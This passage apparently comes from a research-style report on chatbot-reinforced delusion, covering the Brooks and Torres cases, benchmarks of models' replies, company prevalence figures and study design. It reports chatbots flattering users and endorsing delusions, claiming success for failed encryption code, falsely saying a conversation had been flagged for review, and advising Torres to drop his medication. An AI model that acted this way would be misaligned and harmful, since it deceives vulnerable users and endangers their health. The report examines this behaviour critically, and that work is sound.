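| Question | Persuasion | Motivated reasoning | Chatbot-reinforced delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the direction of the belief? | A sender, in advance | The user, in advance | Often nobody in advance; it emerges from the conversation or from an illness |
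| What keeps it in place? | The arguments, as long as they seem good | A wish or a loyalty, with reasons good enough to defend it | Something that counter-arguments don't reach, perhaps helped by the chatbot's agreement |
| How does it respond to evidence from outside the chat? | It usually shifts | It resists, but gives way when the person runs out of answers | It hardly shifts, or absorbs the evidence |
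| Is it one opinion, or does it reorganise a life? | Usually one opinion | Usually one opinion or allegiance | It often takes over sleep, work and relationships |
| Do other people share it? | Often | Often, and their approval may be the motive | Usually not, apart from the chatbot's agreement |
| What happens when the chatbot is withdrawn? | It fades slowly as other messages arrive | Little, because the person finds another source | It may fade, persist or return |

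No single question separates delusion, persuasion and motivated reasoning. The first question works well for identifying persuasion, because there is usually an instruction or a campaign to find. It is less useful for telling Devon's case from Paul's, since each man supplied much of the material himself. The third question is the best guide to delusion, but only if the person has heard an answer to their actual reasons from a source they trust.

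The second question is the hardest, because the reasons people give for a belief may not be what sustains it. One test is to remove a reason and see whether the belief weakens. If Marta learns that the bus figures were wrong, she should become less sure about the road charge. If Paul's chatbot retracted everything it had written about being conscious and he stayed just as sure, its replies would no longer be what kept him convinced.

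The fourth and fifth questions are easy to answer but also easy to overinterpret. A woman whose friend persuades her to enter a convent will reorganise her whole life around a belief, and a scientist with a new theory may be the only person who holds it for years, but neither is deluded for that reason. A disrupted life or a solitary belief is a stronger sign of delusion when the person has also stopped responding to evidence about the belief.

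### Three changes to the chatbot

To judge what the chatbot contributed, it can help to imagine that an honest chatbot had replaced it from the first message. The honest chatbot is just as patient and friendly, but it gives the evidence on both sides and disagrees when the user is wrong. Marta would end up wherever the evidence on road charges pointed, which might be where she is now. Devon would get his ten reasons with a note that there are good reasons on the other side, and he would probably skip the note. If the original chatbot's replies built Paul's belief, he would not have formed it with the honest chatbot. If he was becoming ill anyway, he might have developed a different delusion.

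Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots with the same simulated user, who showed symptoms of psychosis. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to slow the user down. Because the user was simulated, the test can't show whether a real person would have listened.

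The second change is to reverse the chatbot's stance. If the belief came from persuasion, it should move the other way, as beliefs did when Costello and colleagues told the same model to argue for or against conspiracy theories. Devon would argue back or close the window. Paul's chatbot had no position of its own to reverse, so the nearest equivalent is a chatbot that disagreed with him whenever the original agreed. That might have stopped him in the first week, but by the fifth he might have concluded that the manufacturer was forcing the chatbot to deny its consciousness.

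Reversal therefore separates Marta from the other two, but it may not separate Devon from Paul, since both could end up unmoved. Devon would still feel that he had to answer the disagreement, whereas Paul could treat it as more evidence that he was right.

A final test is to take the chatbot away. Marta's new opinion would probably fade in part over the next month, and Devon would go back to his campaign websites. Paul's belief should weaken over days or weeks if the replies were sustaining it, and persist if an illness was. Hospital cases rarely show which was responsible, because patients tend to catch up on sleep and start medication at about the same time as they lose the chatbot. Distress at losing a chatbot doesn't help either, since anyone fond of one might feel it.

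### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a father, asked a question about pi that grew into more than 300 hours of conversation with a chatbot. He lost his certainty in his theory when Gemini rejected it. He gave the *New York Times* his entire chat history, and its account, reprinted by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, traces his belief from the first afternoon.

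In May 2025 Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from outside Toronto, told ChatGPT that physicists seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". They soon had a mathematical framework, which ChatGPT named "Chronoarithmics", and ChatGPT told him the framework could break the encryption that protects payments. Over three weeks Brooks wrote 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million in reply.

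Nobody had chosen this belief in advance, so it was not persuasion in the narrow sense. Motivated reasoning fits a little better. Brooks had lost a business during his divorce, and ChatGPT's replies suggested his ideas might be worth millions. But he also asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, which is unusual for someone protecting a conclusion.

The effects on Brooks's life were much like those on Paul's. He skipped meals, slept less, neglected his work, and sent warnings to the US National Security Agency. Unlike Paul, he had others who came to share his belief in the discovery, including his best friend. Their agreement was not independent evidence, because everything they knew about the discovery came from Brooks and his chatbot.

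Very little outside evidence reached him at first. One government mathematician answered his warnings and asked for proof. ChatGPT told him the others were silent because his findings were so serious. Even so, Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that the silence began to make him doubt. He then described the work to Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at "approaching 0%". He confronted ChatGPT, which eventually admitted that none of it was true, and he stopped believing it.

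This looks like the first thought experiment carried out in real life, but Gemini's honest answer was only part of the reason it worked. When the reporters had versions of Gemini and Claude continue Brooks's conversation from excerpts, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had, no matter where they joined. Starting a conversation without the accumulated history apparently helped Brooks more than switching to a different company's chatbot.

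Two clinicians disagreed about whether Brooks had been ill. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read hundreds of pages of the chat and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought his cannabis use was significant, though Brooks says he had smoked for decades without trouble. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Neither had examined him while he held the belief. Vasan was judging from a transcript, and the therapist first saw him in July, more than a month after he had stopped believing it.

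On the six questions, Brooks resembles someone with a delusion in how much the belief took over his life, but not in how he responded to outside evidence. He looked for an independent judgement and accepted it. "Delusional spiral" describes what happened to him well, but "delusion" is doubtful if it means a belief that correction can't change.

A man named James gave up a similar belief in a different way. He thought ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI. Then he read an article about Brooks and recognised his own story within a few paragraphs. Seeing how such a belief can arise was enough to change his mind, without any argument about machine consciousness. The simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model changes her mind for much the same reason once she learns how the chatbot picked its facts. James and Brooks both became moderators in the Human Line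 support group, where reporters can find people who have recovered more easily than people who still believe.

### Fabricated evidence and bad testimony

Brooks asked for proof and seemed to get it. ChatGPT wrote real programs to break encryption, and when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks didn't have the expertise to notice. Terence Tao, the UCLA mathematician who looked at the work for the *New York Times*, says language models often cheat when someone asks them for code to verify a claim.

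A patient who believes she has diabetes because a laboratory invented her test results is not deluded. Brooks's belief could likewise be a reasonable response to false testimony. He later said he felt as if he had been scammed, and we don't normally diagnose fraud victims with delusions.

Even an expert can half believe a chatbot's false reports. After Brooks realised what was happening, ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had flagged their conversation for review at OpenAI, which it could not do. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, read these messages when he studied the transcript. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Adler knew ChatGPT lacked this ability, but the messages were so emphatic that he wondered whether his knowledge was out of date. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that ChatGPT could not flag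 conversations for review.

Brooks mostly took his doubts back to ChatGPT, which helped little. To see why, suppose a man starts with odds of 1 to 999 that his discovery is real. He thinks his chatbot would confirm a real discovery 90% of the time and a false one 30% of the time, so one confirmation triples the odds, raising the probability from 0.1% to about 0.3%. If he asks seven times and counts each confirmation as new evidence, he ends up about 69% sure. But a chatbot that has already called the discovery real will probably do so again, so the other six answers add almost no evidence, and he should still be at about 0.3%.

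Many healthy people would make the mistake of counting one source seven times, so a belief isn't a delusion just because it rests on fabricated confirmation. It becomes a candidate if the person still holds it after getting good reason to think the confirmation was fabricated. Paul also has a source for his belief, because his chatbot tells him that it is conscious. His sister gave him a reason to distrust what it says, but his belief didn't change.

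A person with a reasonable belief can still need urgent attention. Brooks was hardly eating or sleeping, and he had suicidal thoughts after the belief collapsed. The more sensibly he responded to false reports, the more the product explains what happened, which may also affect how people assign blame. He is suing OpenAI, and *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) summarises his claim that ChatGPT dragged him into delusion and destroyed his reputation.

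### Eugene Torres

Torres, a 42-year-old accountant, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that our world is a computer simulation. Over the next week, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted by Longreads (2025), he came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. On ChatGPT's instructions, he gave up his sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug, took more ketamine, and cut ties with his friends and family.

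Gruber (2025), a technology writer, objects that Torres raised the simulation idea himself, and that someone taking those drugs doesn't sound completely stable to begin with. The first point is correct, but it doesn't show that Torres set the direction of the belief. Many people ask about simulation theory, but ChatGPT applied it to Torres personally, replying that the world "was built to contain you". As for the second point, Torres and his mother say that he had no history of illness that might cause a break with reality, and many people who take drugs for anxiety or poor sleep never have such a break.

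More importantly, stopping a sleeping pill can make it hard to sleep, and ketamine can make the world seem unreal even without a chatbot. ChatGPT may therefore have done some of the damage through its medical advice, as in the bromide case. If so, taking the chatbot away would not have fully helped until the ketamine wore off and he was sleeping again.

Torres had stopped seeing people, so he encountered very little outside evidence about his belief. According to Tom's Hardware, he says that a message urging him to get help once appeared in the chat and then vanished, and that ChatGPT explained it as outside interference. Later he rightly accused ChatGPT of flattering him and demanded the truth. Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'* quotes the reply, which flattered him again by saying that he had been meant to break, that 12 other people had already broken, and that he was the first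 to survive and demand reform.

His case seems closer to delusion than Brooks's. The belief was about him personally, it changed how he lived within days, and the chatbot offered an explanation for each sign that something was wrong. But nobody can say how fixed the belief was, since hardly anyone had the chance to argue with him. A friend who reached him early that week might have talked him out of it.

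### A convert, a lover and a mathematician

One hard case would be a woman who has believed for two weeks that an election was stolen. She found the theory in online videos and now uses a chatbot to work out how the fraud happened and who was responsible. Persuasion best explains how she came to believe it. The theory existed before she opened the chat, other people hold it, and answering her particular reasons would probably weaken her belief somewhat, as it did for many participants in the debunking experiments. Motivated reasoning will explain more as she makes friends through the theory and has more to lose by giving it up. Her case would look more like delusion if she decided that the conspirators were sending her messages through the chatbot, because even most of her new friends would probably find that belief strange.

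Her friends can keep the theory from becoming too personal while also helping to sustain it. Osler (2025) suggests in *Hallucinating with AI* that the members of a cult or a community of conspiracy theorists may share a single delusion spread across the group. So other people sharing a belief is only modest evidence that it is not a delusion.

The second person is a man in love with his chatbot. He knows it is a language model and doesn't think it is conscious, but he talks to it every night. It has changed his life, and he would grieve if the company retired it, as Paul might. Yet he has no false belief, so the questions about what sustains a false belief and how it responds to evidence don't apply to him. Adding up the six answers to get a score would therefore be a mistake.

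Two other people show what a delusion would add. In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, Micky Small went to the beach for a date with a fellow writer named Aven, who never came. Alexander Taylor, the Florida man who grieved for a ChatGPT persona, planned revenge because he believed OpenAI had killed her. The man in love does not expect anyone to meet him at a beach, and if the company retired his chatbot, he would know it had switched off a program.

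The third person is a retired engineer who spends two months working on a famous mathematical problem with a chatbot, sleeps badly, and announces that she has solved it. Her proof is correct, but her family has read about Brooks and fears that she is delusional.

In 2025, the unlikelihood of her claim would have been a good reason to doubt it. That reason is weaker now that AI systems have solved major open problems, because an amateur working with such a system may have a proof she could not have found alone.

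The engineer's family should pay more attention to whether she will accept a check that doesn't depend on the chatbot. She could run the proof through Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. She should do this on her own computer, because a chatbot can falsely report that the proof passed, and a mathematician should confirm that the statement Lean checked is the famous problem. Tao found that Brooks's work blurred precise mathematical terms with looser meanings of the same words, so it would not have passed Lean's check.

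A user's proof can be correct even if she reasoned badly, just as a husband who infers an affair from the coats in the hall can turn out to be right. If she was certain before anyone checked the proof and would have stayed certain after a failed check, she was right by luck. The content of a user's claims is still informative when it goes well beyond the mathematics. For example, Brooks's formula was supposed to power a levitation beam and a force-field vest.

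### One continuum or several processes

Some psychiatrists would object that these cases differ only in degree. In *The Rise of “AI Psychosis”*, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe delusions as on a continuum of conviction. A person who is not completely convinced of a delusional idea may still give it up, but complete conviction can make the idea practically impossible to challenge. They think chatbots mostly strengthen ideas people already have, and that even a small increase in conviction can matter clinically.

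Brooks's recovery fits this account. Well before Gemini changed his mind, his repeated requests for reality checks showed that he was not fully convinced, so the explanation is not just hindsight.

A gradual increase in certainty can also produce what looks like a separate category. Under Bayes' rule, a person who is 99% sure drops to 50% on seeing evidence that favours the other side by 99 to 1. A person who is 99.99% sure drops only to about 99% on the same evidence. At exactly 100%, no evidence can lower the person's confidence. Someone could therefore become more certain by small steps until evidence can no longer correct them.

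The broader continuum view of psychosis applies the same idea to whole populations. Many people who never become ill occasionally have a paranoid thought or hear their name when nobody has called it, and on this view such experiences are mild forms of what patients have. Critics reply that two experiences can look alike on a questionnaire but have different causes, as a cough can come from a cold or from lung cancer. Nielsen and Osler regard psychosis as a qualitatively different state. A person whose anxiety worsens usually still knows that the worry is excessive, whereas a person with psychosis can no longer see the matter as others would. Nielsen and Osler accept that delusional conviction sometimes builds gradually and that the border is hard to draw.

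Even if the continuum view is right about delusions, persuasion and motivated reasoning may not lie on the same scale. A lifelong party loyalist may be surer that her party is right than Brooks ever was of his formula. That doesn't put her closer to delusion than he was, because her belief doesn't disrupt her sleep or her job, millions of people share it, and she can usually imagine how an opponent sees things.

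### A delusion spread across person and machine

Osler questions a different assumption, that a delusion is entirely in the user's head. She starts from a 1998 thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes a museum's address in a notebook he always carries and checks it when he wants to go there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. Osler prefers to treat this as a matter of degree. The more a person uses and trusts a tool, and the more closely it fits them, the more their thinking is spread across the person and the tool.

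Osler applies this to Jaswant Singh Chail, the man with the crossbow at Windsor Castle. Chail believed he was an assassin from the *Star Wars* universe. His Replika companion, "Sarai", helped him keep and develop his plan, as a notebook might, but it also replied that it still loved him and that he was well trained. Osler argues that this double role, as a tool and as something like another person, made his delusion feel like a reality he shared with someone. She calls the result a *distributed delusion*, which doesn't require the machine to believe anything.

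Osler also speculates that Sarai's agreement may have made Chail's belief seem real enough to act on. Psychiatrists have long observed that many patients don't act on their delusions. Eugen Bleuler, writing in the early twentieth century, remarked that none of the patients who believed they were generals ever tried to behave like one. But other patients have acted on delusions without encouragement, so Chail's case alone can't establish that Sarai's agreement led him to act.

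The idea fits Brooks's theory well, since neither he nor ChatGPT would have produced that theory alone. It also leads to a prediction about the third thought experiment. Just as Otto no longer remembers the address without his notebook, a person whose delusion is partly in the chatbot should lose part of it when the chatbot is taken away. That is plausible for the details, which Brooks might have struggled to reconstruct without ChatGPT's million words of replies. It is less plausible for the conviction, since Paul is just as sure that the chatbot chose him when his phone is in another room.

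Osler deliberately uses "delusion" more loosely than psychiatrists do. Her examples include a person who gets a chatbot to confirm that he was the wronged partner in a break-up. Her broader usage draws attention to a mechanism that ordinary and clinical cases may share, but it doesn't explain the difference between Devon and Paul.

### Whether belief changes first

Nielsen and Osler think that the focus on belief starts too late, because a person's sense of what is real and ordinary can change before any particular false belief appears. They call this change *existential drift*, and a false belief may never follow it. They contrast it with Morrin and others' *epistemic drift*, in which a person gradually loses confidence in shared reality and accepted knowledge, for instance by trusting the chatbot over other sources.

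They argue that we experience the world as real partly because other people experience it too, from their own positions. Osler gives the example of hearing a ringing noise and asking her partner whether he hears it. If he doesn't, she suspects her tinnitus. A chatbot answers as though it shared the user's situation, but it has no independent view of it and mostly works from what the user has said. This will do little harm to someone with plenty of friends, but someone with few may come to rely on a chatbot that confirms what they say and never corrects them.

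Nielsen and Osler describe two forms of this drift. Some people would notice a growing tension between the world they share with the chatbot and the one around them. Others would still feel they had company, so they would not feel the loneliness that might have warned them. The psychiatrist Tom Pollak's episode of The Thinking Mind Podcast includes the related complaint that "belief" is too narrow a word for what these conversations change, and that arguing over whether the results are really delusions distracts psychiatry from a much larger social problem.

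The Danish student's case fits existential drift in one respect, because his feeling that ChatGPT knew him came before his beliefs about the Herd. But he described this feeling after he had recovered, when he knew what it had led to. The feeling could also count as his first false belief.

Nielsen and Osler call their account speculative, but researchers could test part of it. They could ask heavy users every week what they believe, whom they trust, and whether familiar places and people still feel ordinary, then see which answers change first. The closest existing evidence is the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which sycophancy slightly lowered people's satisfaction with their social interactions but had no clear effect on their certainty. That is the order we would expect from existential drift, although a slight drop in social satisfaction is much less severe than losing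 a sense of what is real.

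## Measuring harm to individuals

Researchers who ask heavy chatbot users about their beliefs every week must also decide how to analyze the answers. Most persuasion experiments average them. Averaging suits Marta's case, but Devon's belief never changed, and an average may not show Paul's case at all.

### What an average leaves out

Two hypothetical chatbots affect how strongly users believe a false claim, with users rating their own belief from 0 to 100. Chatbot A raises every user's rating by 3 points, while Chatbot B raises one user in 1,000 by 90 points and doesn't affect the rest. Researchers test each chatbot on 1,000 people and compare them with 1,000 people who use neither. Changes in ratings from unrelated causes have a standard deviation of 25 points.

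The *standard error* measures how far chance typically moves the difference between two groups from the true effect. Here it is 25 × √(2/1,000), or about 1.1 points. Chatbot A's effect is 2.7 times that size, so a trial like this would detect it about three-quarters of the time.

Chatbot B's average effect is 90/1,000, or 0.09 points, so researchers would need about 1.2 million people in each group for a good chance of detecting it. In a group of only 1,000, there is a 37% chance that B affects nobody. If it does affect someone, the researchers may well mistake the 90-point jump for an error in filling in the form.

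Harm to individuals depends on more than the number of points moved. By that measure, A would do 33 times as much harm as B, but few people would live differently because of 3 points, while B's one user might stop sleeping and lose a job. A small shift across an electorate can still matter to an institution.

Counting large changes works better for B. If the unrelated changes follow a bell curve, about 7 people in 10,000 will rise by more than 80 points without any chatbot, and B would roughly double that number. Detecting the difference would take about 37,000 people per group, which is still a very large trial. A large change also isn't necessarily a delusion. The participant whose belief in chemtrails jumped from 49 to 99 dropped to 10 after one correction.

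The right measure of persuasion is the average change in belief relative to a control group, provided researchers also record whether people ended up nearer the truth. To detect motivated reasoning, researchers could give people equally strong evidence for and against a belief and compare how far each moves them. Devon would stand out on this test, although his average never changes. For delusions, researchers need to count the people affected and find out how each person holds the belief and how it has affected their life.

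### Tests of chatbots' replies

Most existing tests leave out users. Researchers send a chatbot messages that a deluded person might write, then grade the replies.

For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages suggesting psychotic symptoms and 79 matching ordinary ones. They sent each message to three versions of ChatGPT on 28 and 29 August 2025, and clinicians rated the 474 replies blind. The odds of a worse rating were 9 times as high for the psychotic messages with GPT-5 Auto, 14 times with GPT-4o and 43 times with the free version. These odds ratios are larger than the ratios between the underlying percentages. If 5% of replies to ordinary messages were poor, for example, odds 9 times as high would mean 32% of replies to psychotic messages were poor, and odds 43 times as high would mean 69%.

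*JAMA Psychiatry* published the study in March 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), the researchers next want to assess separately whether a chatbot recognises psychosis, avoids reinforcing it, treats it as urgent and points the user to help. A chatbot could therefore get a poor rating for failing to point the user to help, as well as for agreeing with a delusion.

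Single messages also lack the history that builds up in a long conversation. Psychosis-bench (Au Yeung and others, 2025) used simulated users, and many models confirmed those users' delusions. *DelusionEval* (August 2026) replays 589 excerpts from real logs, averaging about 19 messages each. Another language model judges whether each new reply shows any of 16 behaviours. The table gives results for the "delusional" category, which includes endorsing a delusion.

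| Source of the replies | Share showing delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11% |

Comparing GPT-5.4 with the original chatbots overstates the improvement, because the researchers picked these excerpts for their bad replies. GPT-4o did much better when it answered the same messages again, although the test left out ChatGPT's memory and standing instructions, which may have made the original replies worse. The drop from 50% to 16% is a fairer estimate of the progress.

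A model that does well on one kind of harm can still do badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, rarely endorsed delusions, but it discouraged self-harm or violence only 5% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4. Adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation history raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41%.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models in November and December 2025 with a script of 30 messages, one per day. In the script, a stressed and isolated man begins by asking about online privacy and gradually becomes psychotic, with AI as part of his delusions. Four psychology students rated the models' replies.

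| Model | First reply to treat the problem as clinical | First advice to step away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Never |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Never |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Day 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | Never |

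An earlier day isn't always better, because by day 3 the man has only slept badly, worried about being watched, and asked whether companies can track people closely enough to influence them. Sterna and colleagues think Claude Haiku 4.5 medicalised his worries too soon. They had no script in which a healthy person asks similar questions, so they couldn't measure how often a model would wrongly treat such a person as ill. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) comes closer to that comparison, with matched conversations that vary delusional content separately from distress. The man in Sterna and colleagues' script also gets worse on schedule however good the advice he receives, so the script can't show whether a model's advice would help him.

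A model may also behave differently in the product people use than in researchers' tests. Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection for programmers that makes testing easy to automate. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) also had human assistants copy a simulated user's messages into the ordinary ChatGPT window. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the window, and suggested outside help one-fortieth as often. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

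Results also varied with the test date. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API. By early October the proportions had reversed, although OpenAI still offered the model under the same name. In the chat window, where people normally use it, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, but it still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply.

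The newest of these measures dates from November 2026. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft argue that harm cannot be measured directly from chat data, because it depends on the user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations. They instead count eight risky chatbot behaviours, including claims of consciousness and promises of unconditional agreement. A lightweight program picks out suspicious replies and a language model checks them. On human-labelled replies, 86% of the system's flags were correct and it found 76% of the real instances, averaged across the eight behaviours.

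These behaviours do accompany delusional spirals. Every user whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had encountered a chatbot that misrepresented its sentience or abilities. But endorsing a false belief is not one of the eight behaviours. ChatGPT could have told Allan Brooks that his formula would power a levitation beam without exhibiting any of them.

None of these tests measures a user's belief, because nobody was using the chatbot during the test. The newest models in *DelusionEval*, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also predate GPT-6 Astra.

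### What companies find in their own traffic

Companies can search the conversations of real users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 people. Such signs appeared in about 0.01% of messages.

The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is only one of the illnesses that can produce these signs. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, about 2.7 million of them would have schizophrenia, nearly five times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's figure therefore isn't evidence that ChatGPT users are unusually likely to be ill, or that they are unusually healthy. It could be lower because many people with schizophrenia have no obvious symptoms in a given week or don't reveal them to a chatbot.

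Detection errors make the comparison harder still. If 400,000 of 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a program that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.03% of everyone else would flag 320,000 people correctly and about 240,000 by mistake. It would flag about 560,000 people in total, or 0.07% of all users, and more than four in ten of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

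We also can't work out from a weekly figure how many people are affected over a year. The total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same users show signs every week, to about 29 million, if they are different users each week. The number of users has also grown. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts it at more than 900 million a week. At the same rate, that would mean 630,000 people a week.

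*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, used Anthropic's models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 by their *disempowerment potential*, which includes the potential to distort a user's view of reality. The potential for such distortion was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, meaning that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or given fabricated information. Claude validated what the user already thought much more often than it invented information.

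OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% measure different things. OpenAI's figure is a share of users, based on signs of illness, whereas Anthropic's is a share of conversations, based on the possible effects of Claude's replies. Paul would count towards OpenAI's figure even if every reply he received had been sensible. A conversation in which a lawyer received an invented court ruling could count towards Anthropic's figure even if the lawyer was not deluded.

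Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user writing "you've opened my eyes" or acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. Of these measures, this one comes closest to capturing what users believe. The figure is probably an underestimate, because someone who acts on a false belief may never return to tell Claude. The study also covers only single conversations, so it can't show whether a user still held the belief a week later or gave it up when a friend objected.

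The severity ratings are also less certain than they appear. More than 95% of the automatic ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a program that rated every severe case as moderate would still be within one level on those cases. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential more often than average, so a company that relied on thumbs-up clicks would have counted many of them as successes.

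### Clinical scales

Psychiatrists have scales for the beliefs themselves. A clinician using the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales interviews a patient and scores a delusion from 0 to 4 on six items covering preoccupation, conviction, distress and disruption to life. The Brown Assessment of Beliefs Scale focuses more on how fixed the belief is, for instance whether the patient has tried to disprove it and how they explain other people's disagreement. Paul would score high for conviction on either scale but perhaps close to zero for distress, so a single total would make him look less ill than he is.

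The Peters Delusions Inventory, which is suitable for the general public, asks 21 questions about unusual beliefs and experiences. Anyone who answers yes to a question also rates how distressing, preoccupying and convincing the idea is. Many healthy people answer yes to several. One question asks whether electrical devices such as computers can influence the way you think. Because experiments have shown that chatbots can change people's opinions, a well-informed person could reasonably answer yes with complete conviction. Researchers studying chatbots would need to reword that question, which would make scores harder to compare with older ones.

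A survey could give this inventory to thousands of people and ask how they use chatbots, but such research has hardly begun. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) included 119 papers, but only seven focused on "AI psychosis", and that literature was mostly conceptual.

Even a strong correlation between delusion-like beliefs and chatbot use wouldn't show which came first, since people with unusual ideas may seek out a chatbot that never objects to them. A survey would still be useful because it would include heavy users who came to no harm, most of whom are missed by searches of hospital records.

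### When raters disagree

For most of these measures, someone has to decide whether a message or a report describes a delusion, and trained people often disagree. Two clinicians read each of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project. They gave the same answer about delusions for 70.8% of the reports, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

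Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa was 0.52 for delusions, which implies that the raters would have agreed on about 39% of the reports by chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare events. For 93.5% of reports, the raters agreed on whether the user had harmed someone else, yet kappa was only 0.27. Hardly any reports mentioned such harm, so two raters who nearly always answered no would have agreed about 91% of the time by chance.

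Morrin and colleagues think agreement on delusions was only moderate because the accounts were short and often didn't describe how sure the person was or how they tested their belief against reality. A third rater settled the 54 reports on which the first two disagreed, so as many as 54 of the 102 reports counted as delusional could rest on one person's judgement. The finding that chatbots had validated the belief in 50 of the 102 is even less certain, because kappa for validation was also 0.52.

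Such errors also make real differences look smaller. Suppose that 20% of heavy users and 10% of light users are deluded. Raters who recognise 80% of the deluded people and wrongly count 15% of the others as deluded would report rates of 28% and 21.5%, so heavy users would appear 1.3 times as likely to be deluded instead of twice as likely. These error rates are realistic, because if half of a set of reports described delusions, two raters who made such mistakes independently would agree on about 71% of them, almost exactly the Human Line figure.

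Better definitions can help raters agree. Sterna and colleagues first asked raters whether a model had told the user to disengage, and agreement was only 0.17 on a scale similar to kappa. Some raters had apparently counted any advice to see a professional. When the researchers defined that advice separately from advice to stop using the chatbot, two coders reached a kappa of 0.90 on advice to stop. But raters can find advice to stop in the text itself. To judge whether a belief is a delusion, they need to know how the person responds to evidence, and a better definition won't help if the report omits that information.

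### A study that could tell them apart

A better study would start before anyone is ill and question the same people repeatedly. Each week, participants would name the ideas they had discussed most with a chatbot and rate how confident they were that each was true. A fixed list of beliefs wouldn't work because it would miss ideas that researchers wouldn't think to ask about, such as the Danish student's about the Herd.

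Every month or so, researchers would offer each participant outside evidence about one of these ideas, sometimes for it and sometimes against it. The evidence should come from a source the participant had named at the start as trustworthy. Researchers should record changes in odds as well as percentage points, because percentage points understate changes near certainty. A drop from 99% to 97% is only two points, but it reduces the odds by two-thirds.

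Marta's confidence should follow the evidence in both directions, Devon's should move more easily when the evidence suits him, and Paul's should hardly move. One round wouldn't be enough to tell them apart, because a sensible person may have good reason to doubt a particular study.

A watch could record sleep, and participants could note how often they saw friends and whether they had taken drugs. Dated records would help show whether someone stopped sleeping before or after the belief took hold. With permission, researchers would also collect the chat logs, which show who introduced an idea and how the chatbot replied. Psychiatrists would interview participants at set times, and sooner if their answers became worrying. They should first make a diagnosis without seeing the logs, so that a dramatic conversation doesn't influence their judgement. Two psychiatrists should interview enough of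 the same participants to measure how well their diagnoses agree.

The main practical obstacle is sample size. If 3 people in 10,000 have a first psychotic episode each year, a one-year study of 10,000 heavy users would find only about three cases. Reliably detecting a 50% increase in risk would take about 260,000 heavy users and as many similar people who use chatbots little.

Researchers could instead recruit people who already have early signs of psychosis. If 10% of them normally became psychotic within a year and heavy chatbot use raised this to 15%, about 700 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The result might not apply to someone like the Danish student, who had no psychiatric history. Researchers could also compare the earlier chat logs of patients in a first episode of psychosis with those of similar people who stayed well. This needs far fewer participants,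 but an illness can change how someone uses a chatbot months before anyone notices the illness.

Observation alone wouldn't show whether a chatbot caused a delusion, and researchers can't ethically assign people to a chatbot they expect to make them deluded. They can instead randomly assign half of the participants to keep their usual chatbot and half to use a version meant to be safer, such as one that agrees less or ends conversations at midnight. If fewer people in the second group developed fixed false beliefs, the change to the chatbot would probably be the reason.

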